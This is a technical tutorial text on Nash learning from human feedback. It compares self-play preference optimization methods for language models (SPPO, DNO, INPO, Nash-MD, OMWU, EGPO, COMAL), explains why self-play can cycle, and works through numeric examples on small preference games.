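Replacing the opponent with the latest policy after each round can hide the problem. Suppose a developer starts with a model that always answers D and, without a penalty, trains each new model to beat the previous one. The trained models answer C, B, A and then C again. Each beats its predecessor by a clear margin, yet the fourth trained model is the same as the first. Testing each new model against all earlier ones would reveal this, because the third trained model, which answers A, loses to the first 80% of the time.

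## Training a policy towards a Nash equilibrium

The models in the last example cycle because each one moves all the way to the best reply. If each model takes only a small step towards it, the average of the models approaches the Nash policy. Munos and colleagues named this approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). The methods below differ mostly in how they take this step with a neural network.

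### One policy plays both sides

The objective is

maximize over π: the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The best possible value is 1/2, because an opponent can always hold π to 1/2 by copying it, and the Nash policy scores at least 1/2 against every opponent. Finding the Nash policy seems to take two models, one for π and one for its strongest opponent, but training two large models against each other is unstable and needs extra memory.

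Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that training towards the equilibrium requires only one model. Suppose two learners start from the same policy and follow the same learning rule. Because the game is symmetric, both get the same feedback in the first round and make the same update. They therefore stay identical in every later round, which makes the second learner redundant.

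With one learner, the regret argument for sparring also gets shorter. Let R be the most by which the learner's total can fall short of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself, so for every opponent π,

Σ_t [P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2] ≤ R

Dividing by the number of rounds T shows that no opponent beats the average of the T policies with probability above 1/2 + R/T.

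### The multiplicative-weights update

The previous section's objective had an opponent μ and a reference policy π_ref. Put the current policy π_t in both roles and write the penalty strength as 1/η:

maximize over π: P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

The solution has the same form as before:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

Here η is the step size (earlier it denoted the judges' reliability), and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the multiplicative-weights update, a standard way to solve zero-sum games. The table shows one step with η = 1 on the four-option matrix from the section on targets, starting from equal probabilities.

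| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Win rate against the starting policy | 0.463 | 0.538 | 0.638 | 0.363 |
| exp(win rate) | 1.588 | 1.712 | 1.892 | 1.437 |
| New probability | 0.240 | 0.258 | 0.285 | 0.217 |
| Win rate against the new policy | 0.451 | 0.544 | 0.618 | 0.347 |

C gains the most, but its lead over B in win rate shrinks from 0.100 to 0.074. The new policy produces more of B, which beats C, and less of D, which C beats easily. If C keeps growing, B eventually becomes the better reply.

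The bound on R takes only a few lines. For any opponent π, the update changes the KL divergence between the opponent and the learner by

KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = η · P(π ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

The win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 under π_t, so log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

Σ_t [P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_1)/η + ηT/8

With the best choice of η, the opponent's advantage over the average policy is at most √(KL(π ‖ π_1)/(2T)).

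The bound depends on how unusual the opponent is, not on the number of possible responses. On the four-option matrix, the advantage is at most 0.08 after 100 rounds. For a language model, if the opponent always gives one response to which the starting model assigned a probability of 10⁻²⁰, limiting the opponent's advantage to 0.1 takes about 2,300 rounds. Swamy and colleagues show that the gap shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T when one option beats all others by a clear margin and no margin among the others is larger.

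### Regressing on win rates

A language model can't apply the update directly, because Z_t is a sum over all possible responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn it into a regression problem. Their method is known as SPPO. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log[π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

SPPO replaces log Z_t with η/2 and trains the policy to make the two sides as close as possible. A full training run has these steps:

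1. Start from the reference model as π_1. Choose a step size η and a number K of responses per prompt.
2. Draw a set of prompts and sample K responses to each from the current policy π_t.
3. Ask the judge, usually a preference model, for the probability that each response beats each of the others.
4. Average these probabilities for each response. The result, ŵ(y), estimates its win rate against π_t.
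5. Choose the responses to train on. The simplest choice is to keep all K.
6. Starting from π_t, adjust the model's weights to minimize the sum of [log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η · (ŵ(y) − 1/2)]² over the chosen responses.
7. Freeze the result as π_{t+1} and return to step 2 with fresh responses.

With η = 1, a response that wins 70% of the time has a target of 0.2, which means raising its probability by 22%. A response that wins half the time has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same.

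The constant η/2 is always too small, because the average win rate is 1/2 and the exponential function is convex. In the step above, log Z_t is 0.505 instead of 0.5, a negligible error. With η = 10, it is 5.46 instead of 5. The targets would then require probabilities that add up to 1.59, so no policy can meet them all.

DPO and IPO cancel Z_t by comparing two responses, so the probability of both can fall. SPPO has a separate target for each response, so it raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones. Wu and colleagues regard this as a major advantage, particularly when there is only one pair per prompt.

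By their theorem, the average policy's duality gap shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds if every regression finds the exact update. SPPO's published protocol has only three rounds, according to Umer and colleagues. Even on the four-option matrix, the bound after three rounds allows an opponent to win 98% of the time, so evidence that three rounds work has to come from experiments.

### Win rates as rewards

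Swamy and colleagues' method, SPO, keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and changes only the reward. The policy produces several responses, the judge compares them, and each response's reward is its average margin over the others. The reward changes as the policy changes, so a response that used to win by a wide margin gets a lower reward once the policy has learned to produce others as good.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot. Attempts within a run are all at the same task, so they could compare each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. A language model must instead answer each prompt at least twice, because responses to different prompts aren't comparable.

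In one test, three groups each ranked three options consistently, but the majority preferences across the groups formed a cycle. SPO learned the von Neumann winner almost exactly for a wide range of group sizes. In another test, a simulated ant walked on a plane, and the preferences favoured positions slightly further round a circle. The ant swept out full circles during training, so it matched the equilibrium on average, though not at any single moment.

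### Contrasting pairs

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from the same update but remove Z_t by taking differences. Write g_t(y) for log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]. For any two responses, the update requires

g_t(y) − g_t(y') = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)]

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) divides both sides by η (the inverse of the step size in DNO's notation), applies the logistic function σ to each side and minimizes the cross-entropy between the results. The equation holds for every pair, so the pairs can come from any source, including a stronger model.

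The version they trained is simpler. In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 adds one more. GPT-4 also judges the responses and ranks them all by win rate. Training uses only pairs with a large difference in win rate, with the DPO loss and π_t as the reference policy.

This discards most of the information about win rates. The original loss never has a target above σ(1), or 73%, because a difference in win rate can't exceed 1. But the simplified loss sets every target to 100%, which Rosset and colleagues justify by rescaling the win rates and the step size together. Including GPT-4's response also changes the opponent, because each of the model's responses now competes partly with GPT-4's.

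They prove that an exact update always beats the previous policy:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

In the step on the four-option matrix, the new policy wins 51.0% of comparisons with the old one, above the bound of 50.5%. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. The term is misleading when preferences are cyclic, because every model in the previous section's circle also beat its predecessor.

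### Verdicts instead of win rates

SPPO and DNO require an estimate of how often a response beats the current policy. IPO avoids this by replacing the difference in win rates with a single label, as shown in the previous section, and the same substitution works for self-play.

Online IPO, which Calandriello and colleagues proposed in 2024, minimizes the IPO loss on pairs sampled from the current policy. The opponent μ is then the policy itself, so if training converges, the policy is the best response to itself under the penalty and therefore the equilibrium of the regularized game.

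INPO, which *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced, adds a step size so that each round moves only part of the way. Define

h(y) = log π(y|x) − (1 − ηβ) · log π_t(y|x) − ηβ · log π_ref(y|x)

This measures how far the policy has moved from a blend of its current self and the reference policy. INPO samples two responses per prompt from π_t, asks the judge which is better, and minimizes

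loss = Σ [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − η/2]²

If ηβ = 1, the current policy drops out of h, and the loss becomes the IPO loss with π_t as the opponent. Both responses must come from π_t, for the same reason that in IPO both must come from μ.

### Playing against a mixture

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, also solves the regularized game. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, normalized to sum to 1:

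mix_t(y) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y|x)^(ηβ)

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ mix_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ mix_t))

The exact INPO update is the same as Nash-MD's except that it uses P(y ≻ π_t) in the exponent. Both updates start from the mixture, but only Nash-MD also uses it as the opponent.

This small change leads to a stronger theorem. If π* is the regularized equilibrium, each step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

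The first term pulls the policy towards π*, while the second limits how close the policy can get with a constant step size. With a step size of 2/(β(t + 2)), which shrinks over time, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the final policy, so the convergence is last-iterate. Munos and colleagues report that Shani and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for the other update too, but at a speed that depends on the probability of the reference policy's rarest response, which is minute for a language model.

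A language model can't normalize the mixture over whole responses, so in practice the developer mixes the two models' probabilities for each next token. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning. It produces one response y, the mixture produces another, y', and the reward for y is

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Subtracting 1/2 leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces its noise.

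### The methods side by side

| Method | Game | What the judge supplies | Responses per prompt | Frozen policies in each update | Guarantee if every update is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Original | Win probabilities or verdicts | At least 2 | None beyond the RL algorithm's own | Average policy, gap of order 1/√T |
| SPPO | Original | Win probabilities | K | Previous round's | Average policy, gap of order 1/√T |
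| DNO | Original | Ranking by win rate | Several, plus a teacher's | Previous round's | Average policy, and each round beats the last |
| Online IPO | Regularized | Verdicts | 2 | Reference | If training settles, it is at the equilibrium |
| INPO | Regularized | Verdicts | 2 | Previous round's and reference | Last policy, slower if the reference has rare responses |
| Nash-MD | Regularized | Win probabilities or verdicts | 2 | Reference | Last policy, KL of order 1/T |

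The guarantees apply to the average policy, and to use it a developer would have to store all T models and pick one at random for each prompt. SPO and DNO instead return the model that does best on validation data, and the theorems don't cover that model.

### Penalty strength

The penalty strength β determines the target policy in the regularized game. The table gives the equilibrium on the four-option matrix with a uniform reference policy. The last column gives the number of rounds after which Nash-MD's theorem guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.1 from that equilibrium.

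| β | A | B | C | D | Win rate against the strongest opponent | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 38.4% | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 45.9% | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 49.7% | 800,000 |

A strong penalty makes the target easy to reach but hardly better than the reference policy, whose worst win rate is 36.3%. Weakening the penalty brings the target close to the von Neumann winner, but the target may then take far longer to find. Nan and colleagues showed that the number of samples INPO needs can grow exponentially in 1/β.

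SPO, SPPO and DNO have no such penalty in their targets. Only the step size and the number of rounds limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model, so checking the judge on the latest policy's responses is more important with these methods.

### Step size

Each exact multiplicative-weights update can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(η/2). With a step size of η = 1, that is at most a factor of 4.5 over three rounds. This is very little for whole responses, whose probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, so a developer who wants a visible change in three rounds needs a much larger step than the theory recommends.

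Large steps bring back the problem of chasing best replies. With η = 10, the first update on the four-option matrix gives the same policy as the previous section's best reply with β = 0.1. That policy loses to one that always answers B. The next section covers the oscillation that can follow.

### Mixture weight

In Nash-MD's theorem, the reference policy's weight in the mixture is ηβ, which shrinks over time. At a weight of 0, the policy plays against itself, and at 1 it plays only against the starting model. Munos and colleagues kept the weight fixed in their experiments, where they trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used PaLM 2, a large language model, to judge the results.

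| Weight of the reference policy | Win rate against the model with weight 0 | Win rate against the model with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 83.7% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 50.0% |

Munos and colleagues recommend mixture weights between 0.125 and 0.375. The evidence that a mixture beats plain self-play is modest, since the advantage almost vanishes at 0.25. The evidence that it beats playing only against the starting model is much stronger. All the runs used the same untuned settings, so the best weight could differ for another task or learning rate.

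They also tried an opponent whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. The two final models trained this way won 44.5% and 36.2% of comparisons with the self-play model.

### Judge

Whether self-play has to handle preference cycles depends on the judge. If a Bradley-Terry reward model supplies the probabilities, the preferences are transitive, and the Nash policy of the original game gives the response with the highest score. Self-play may still train well in this case, but not because it handles intransitivity.

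The methods also need different information from the judge. SPPO uses the judge's probabilities as numerical targets, so an overconfident judge makes the policy move too far. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that these preference margins are uncalibrated and rescales them according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. This is sensible for near-paraphrases, where a confident verdict probably reflects wording. INPO needs only verdicts, but it must see many such pairs to learn which contests are close and which are lopsided.

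The amount of computation also matters. Wu and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts and PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. With five responses per prompt, one pass over the prompts requires 600,000 comparisons, while INPO would need 60,000. If a General Preference Model (GPM) replaced PairRM, the five-response version would need 300,000 calls.

### Conversations and longer tasks

So far each game has consisted of a single response. In a conversation, an early reply affects what the user writes next, and a judge may be able to compare only the outcomes. MTPO, by Shani and colleagues, applies the same kind of update as INPO to conversations with several turns. SPO can also handle long episodes. The judge compares two whole episodes, and the algorithm divides the resulting reward equally among the steps. Swamy and colleagues prove that this division leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

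In long-term decision problems, the best action could depend on everything that has happened so far, which would make policies hard to store. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, avoid this by defining preferences over moments, each consisting of a state of the environment and the action taken in it. To compare two policies, they independently draw a moment from each policy's long-run behaviour and average the preference margin between the two moments over such draws.

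Some policy that looks only at the current state does as well against every opponent as any policy that remembers the full history. The proof assumes that, under any fixed rule for choosing actions, the environment eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

The equilibrium also takes little computation to find. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion ways to assign one action to each state, and the usual linear program would need a variable for each. The paper's program has 101 variables because it works with the share of time spent on each combination of state and action. For larger problems, the paper gives an iterative algorithm whose error shrinks like 1/√K after K iterations, and tests a neural-network version on 13 tasks.

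Because this model restricts preferences to individual moments, it can't directly express a preference about a whole conversation. For example, it can express a preference for the conversation that solved the user's problem only if the state records whether the problem is solved.

### Several dimensions at once

SPPO reduces each response's results to a single win rate, whereas Umer and colleagues' General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL) scores responses separately in each plane of a GPM before combining the scores. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses, and the GPM scores every pair in each plane. Within each plane, GPRL averages each response's scores against the other seven and rescales these averages to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then adds up each response's rescaled averages across planes, using the GPM's weights. The policy takes a reinforcement learning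 step with this total as the reward.

This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting one plane, for example by writing ever longer answers. Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL prefers a balanced policy to one that gains in a single plane if the weighted losses in the other planes exceed the gain. This follows almost directly from adding up the planes. In practice, the protection comes from the rescaling, which prevents a plane from dominating merely because its scores are large.

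Rescaling can also amplify noise. If all eight responses are equally safe, their tiny differences in a plane that tracks safety are still scaled up to variance 1. The rescaled reward is no longer the win rate of the GPM's game, so the convergence results above don't apply to GPRL.

A monitor tracks each plane's share of the variance before rescaling. If the shares move too far from their starting values, it lowers the weight of the planes that have grown and strengthens the KL penalty. Suppose three planes start with equal shares and one grows to 80% while the others fall to 10% each. At full strength, the correction multiplies the first plane's weight by 0.18 and the others' by 1.41. But the shares could also shift for a good reason, such as accuracy no longer varying because every response is accurate, and the monitor would respond as it does to exploitation.

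### Computing the equilibrium when answering

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still find a Nash equilibrium among its sampled responses. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) propose a method for this, Best-of-Nash, in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. It draws N responses to the user's prompt and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It then uses linear programming to find the von Neumann winner of the resulting table, which is a probability distribution over the responses, and samples the answer from it.

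The quality depends on two numbers. One is ε, the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy. The other is the coverage coefficient C, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest response. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if N is at least 4 · C · log(2/ε), then

duality gap ≤ 3 · ε · C

They define the gap as twice the shortfall from an even win rate.

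On the four-option matrix with a uniform reference policy, C is 4. If ε is 0.05, the theorem requires 60 samples and 1,770 comparisons for a single prompt, and it guarantees a win rate of only 20% against the strongest opponent. A direct calculation for this small case gives at least 36% if all four options appear among the samples. For a language model, C is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can have a worst-case bound of a better order. The preference model can be badly wrong about a response that the reference policy almost never produces, with little effect on ε.

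The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates like the one at the start of this section, applied to the N sampled responses. In the same example, it takes 44 rounds and no further comparisons. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, both algorithms matched the win rate of fine-tuned models. They avoid fine-tuning, but every answer requires N responses and N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so they are better suited to systems that answer few prompts.

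## Why self-play can go in circles and how to stop it

In self-play, each new policy can beat the one before it while becoming easier for other opponents to beat. Most guarantees for the original game cover only the average of all the policies, but developers normally deploy the last one.

### Spiralling away from the equilibrium

If a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and a tie counts as half a win, then rock wins 45% of its games against this policy, paper 65% and scissors 40%. A multiplicative-weights update with step size 1 multiplies each probability by the exponential of its win rate and rescales, which gives new probabilities of 0.473, 0.347 and 0.180. The equilibrium π* plays each option a third of the time, and the KL divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) rises from 0.070 to 0.075. The table continues the calculation.

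| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL(π* ‖ π_t) | Win rate against the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 35.0% |
| 1 | 0.473 | 0.347 | 0.180 | 0.075 | 35.3% |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.399 | 0.168 | 0.081 | 36.8% |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.540 | 0.183 | 0.101 | 36.8% |
| 10 | 0.129 | 0.454 | 0.417 | 0.138 | 33.8% |
| 15 | 0.207 | 0.161 | 0.631 | 0.187 | 26.5% |
| 20 | 0.570 | 0.090 | 0.340 | 0.251 | 37.5% |
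| 25 | 0.658 | 0.257 | 0.085 | 0.314 | 21.4% |

After 25 steps the policy has completed one cycle. Rock is again the most common option, followed by paper and scissors, but the policy is much further from the equilibrium than it was at the start.

The identity behind the previous section's regret bound explains why. Applied to π*, it gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η · P(π* ≻ π_t)

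Every option ties with the equilibrium mix, so P(π* ≻ π_t) is exactly 1/2. As noted in the previous section, log Z_t is at least η/2. The divergence therefore rises at every step unless all three options have the same win rate. The same argument applies to any game with a full-support equilibrium (one that gives every option positive probability).

Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. Near the equilibrium, one full circle takes about 22 steps at step size 1 and multiplies the divergence by six. At step size 0.1, a circle takes about 218 steps and multiplies the divergence by 1.2.

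### Why the average still converges

The regret bound in the previous section limits how much any option can gain on average over all the rounds, so it applies to the average policy even while the latest policy spirals outwards.

In the example, the policies from steps 0 to 24 average 0.352 rock, 0.303 paper and 0.345 scissors. This average mix wins at least 47.9% of the time against any opponent, because the steps with too much rock offset those with too little.

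### Using the average

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, trains each new policy as the best reply to an even mixture of all earlier ones. The mixture converges to the equilibrium, but when the equilibrium is mixed, the newest policy does not approach it, because a best reply is normally a single response. Using the mixture requires storing every model.

Averaging the models' weights takes less computation than averaging their outputs, but only approximates it. In the summarization experiments of Munos and colleagues, the final models trained against such an average lost to plain self-play, as the previous section reported. The averaged models did somewhat better, winning 46.4% and 48.8% of comparisons with the self-play model. Against the final model from the same run, the averaged model won 65.9% of comparisons in one run and 48.0% in the other.

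### Adding a penalty

A penalty for leaving the reference policy pulls the policy back at every step. If the penalty is strong enough, the policy spirals towards the equilibrium instead of away from it. In rock-paper-scissors, with a reference policy that plays each move equally often and a step size of 1, the exact INPO update converges from starting points near the equilibrium once the penalty strength β exceeds about 0.043. With β = 0.01, the same convergence requires a step size below about 0.24.

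The policy then approaches the equilibrium of the regularized game. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, this is also the equilibrium of the original game, but usually the two differ. A smaller penalty weight β brings them closer together, but the number of rounds in Nash-MD's guarantee then grows like 1/β².

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster bound for the exact INPO update. With a constant step size η of at most β/(β² + 1/2), each update multiplies the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ/2, so convergence is linear. On the four-option matrix with β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 60 updates, compared with 8,000 under Nash-MD's bound. Both counts assume exact win rates.

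### Optimistic updates

Plain self-play reacts to the opponent of the last round. The optimistic multiplicative-weights update (OMWU) assumes instead that win rates will keep changing as they just did:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})])

The first step from the same starting point is an ordinary self-play step, because there is no earlier round to learn from, and the divergence rises from 0.070 to 0.075. It then falls to 0.072 and 0.066, whereas under plain self-play it keeps rising, to 0.081 and 0.088. The update needs no extra comparisons if the developer keeps the previous round's win rates.

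*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any step size below 1, OMWU's latest policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after a burn-in period. The earlier proof, from 2020, required a unique equilibrium, and its bounds depended exponentially on 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. The new bounds are polynomial in 1/ε, but the burn-in bound grows like 1/ε⁶, and that factor alone is a trillion when ε is 1%. Chen and colleagues believe that neither the burn-in bound nor the rate is tight. They also cite a 2024 result that, for a broad class of algorithms including OMWU, the latest policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even in games with two actions.

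The theorem requires a full-support equilibrium, which is a severe restriction. The four-option matrix doesn't have one, since its only equilibrium puts no probability on D. No game with two or more options and a Condorcet winner has one. A game with an even number of options and a unique equilibrium can't have one either, by Brandl's result on odd numbers of options. For a language model, almost every prompt has nonsensical responses that lose to all the sensible ones, so the condition could hold only on a restricted set of good responses.

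Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 10 options, and OMWU converged linearly on every matrix they tested. They had constructed most of these matrices to have a suitable equilibrium. OMWU also did better than the alternatives when a small neural network represented the policy over 100 options. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test it on a language model.

### Extragradient updates

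An extragradient update takes a trial step, measures the win rates there and then applies them to the policy it started from. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use this method for the regularized game:

π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}))

With β = 0 and step size 1, the trial step in rock-paper-scissors moves outward, as usual. The real step ends at probabilities of 0.462, 0.349 and 0.189, and the divergence falls to 0.065.

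With exact win rates, EGPO's latest policy converges to the regularized equilibrium, with the distance shrinking by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update. If the reference policy is uniform and β is proportional to the desired accuracy δ, EGPO reaches a duality gap of δ in the original game after roughly 1/δ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Averaging the policies of plain self-play takes about 1/δ² updates. But the proof limits the step size η to 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses, so for a language model the guaranteed progress per update is practically zero.

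Zhou and colleagues also analyse noisy win rates. Noise with variance σ² does not change the convergence rate, but it can add as much as 4σ² · log(3n)/β to the final divergence, which is large when the penalty is weak. With ten responses and β = 0.01, keeping this term below 0.1 takes about 3,400 comparisons per response in each half of every update.

The method needs two rounds of comparisons per update, but each half-update is a single gradient step on a variant of the IPO loss. SPPO and similar methods minimize a new loss in every round, and in practice they stop before reaching the minimum. The IPO variant compares responses drawn uniformly from all possible responses. For a language model these would be mostly gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely.

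### Moving the reference policy

Proximal-point methods keep the penalty but move the policy it refers to. They find the equilibrium of the regularized game with the current policy as the reference, make the result the new reference, and repeat. The exact step satisfies

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/β)

This is a multiplicative-weights update with step size 1/β, except that the win rates are those against the new policy. The change reverses the spiral. For any equilibrium π* of the original game,

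KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = [P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2]/β + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the policy never moves farther from the equilibrium, whatever the penalty strength. In the rock-paper-scissors example with β = 1, the divergence falls from 0.070 to 0.065.

COMAL, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, solves each regularized game with an inner loop of, for example, INPO updates. A weaker penalty (smaller β) allows larger outer steps but makes each inner game harder to solve. By their bound, reducing the inner error tenfold takes 6 updates with β = 1 and 234 with β = 0.1. They prove that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game even if the inner loop stops early, as long as it makes enough progress each time. The theorem gives no overall convergence rate. It again assumes an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every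 response the starting policy can produce, although the calculation above doesn't need this assumption.

Mingzhi Wang and colleagues independently proposed Magnetic Preference Optimization, which also moves the reference policy, here called a magnet. According to Liu and colleagues, its theory requires solving every regularized game exactly, which would take infinitely many inner updates.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a game with three responses, in which B beats A and C beats B with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.8. By the rule for three-cycles, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO circled away from this equilibrium. INPO converged to a different point, as expected of a method for the regularized game, and COMAL reached the equilibrium.

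| Method | What converges | To which equilibrium | Proved rate with exact updates | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Average policy | Original | Gap of order 1/√T | Storing every policy |
| Nash-MD | Latest policy | Regularized | KL of order 1/(β²T) | Slow with a weak penalty |
| INPO, constant step | Latest policy | Regularized | Linear | Step size of order β for a weak penalty |
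| OMWU | Latest policy | Original | Linear after burn-in | Full-support equilibrium |
| EGPO | Latest policy | Regularized, or close to the original if β is small | Linear, or about 1/δ updates for a gap of δ | Two rounds of comparisons per update |
| COMAL | Latest policy | Original | No overall rate | Inner loop, full-support equilibrium |

### Training against a population

Another approach is to keep training against old opponents. Policy-space response oracles, a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, maintains a growing set of policies. In each round, it measures how the policies do against one another, computes the equilibrium of the game limited to those policies, trains a best reply to the equilibrium mix, and adds that reply to the set.

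On the four-option matrix, a developer who starts with D adds C, then B, then A. The equilibrium over all four options is the von Neumann winner, which no further reply can beat. With a language model, however, each addition requires a full training run, and the result is again a mixture of several models.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a league of this kind. Its main agents played against frozen copies of earlier agents, and played more often against the copies that were hardest to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

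Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020 that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how much strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, so a learner needs a varied population to get past intermediate play, while cycles matter less among the best players. Judgments of text may have a different shape, because people mostly agree on which answers are bad but can disagree about which of several good answers is best. The search rankers studied by Dudík and colleagues fit this pattern, with small cycles near the top.

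Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend self-play to n players. Each player starts from the geometric mean of the other players' policies and multiplies it by the exponential of η times each response's average win rate against them:

π_i^(t+1)(y) ∝ [Π_{j≠i} π_j^(t)(y)]^(1/(n−1)) · exp((η/(n−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} P(y ≻ π_j^(t)))

If all players share one judge, the average policy's gap shrinks like 1/√T, no faster than in plain self-play. Players who start from the same model make the same updates and stay identical, so the formula reduces to multiplicative weights for one player, and the latest policy still spirals outwards.

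The practical version replaces the other players with recent checkpoints of the same model. The judge compares only pairs of responses from the current policy, and the checkpoints enter the loss through their log probabilities, so they act more like a moving reference policy than like opponents, as Wu and colleagues call them. Using checkpoints slows the spiral. In rock-paper-scissors with step size 1 and equal weights on the last two policies, the exact update multiplies the divergence by about 1.5 per circle near the equilibrium, compared with six for plain self-play.

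Another version gives each player its own reward model, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. This game is no longer constant-sum, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantee no longer holds. In their main experiment, a single reward model supplied all the preferences, so any gains there didn't come from handling cycles.

### Do language models really go in circles?

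The clear demonstrations come from small games, such as the one with three responses. Evidence from language models is much weaker.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 rounds in one of the longer tests. The judge averaged two reward models, which can produce cyclic preferences. Iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated rapidly in the seventh round. A policy going in circles should eventually recover, but neither method returned to its best level. The deterioration also has other possible explanations. Each round used a sixth of the prompts, so the seventh was the first to reuse old ones. The step size was 500 (Liu and colleagues report its inverse, 0.002), while their theorem would have allowed a step size of only about 0.0013. Reducing the step size to 10 made training more stable but lowered the best win rate. Qwen2.5-7B remained stable with the larger step size.

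COMAL improved throughout, but on Llama it switched from the large step size to the small one after six rounds, and the competing methods did not. The Qwen experiment is a fairer comparison because every method kept the same step size. In that experiment, COMAL won 57.9% of comparisons with INPO and 56.9% with iterative IPO. This is evidence that moving the reference policy helps, but not that the other methods cycle.

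Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive results among their trained models. Nash-MD did slightly better than Magnetic Preference Optimization against the reference policy, but lost to Magnetic Preference Optimization head to head. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but it isn't a cycle, since both models beat the reference policy. Their methods can still be ranked so that each one beats all those below it in a majority of comparisons. The evaluation by Munos and colleagues does contain a cycle. Their reward-trained model beat the self-play model, which beat a Nash-MD model, which beat the reward-trained model, but two of these three contests ended 50.1% to 49.9%, which is too close to mean anything.

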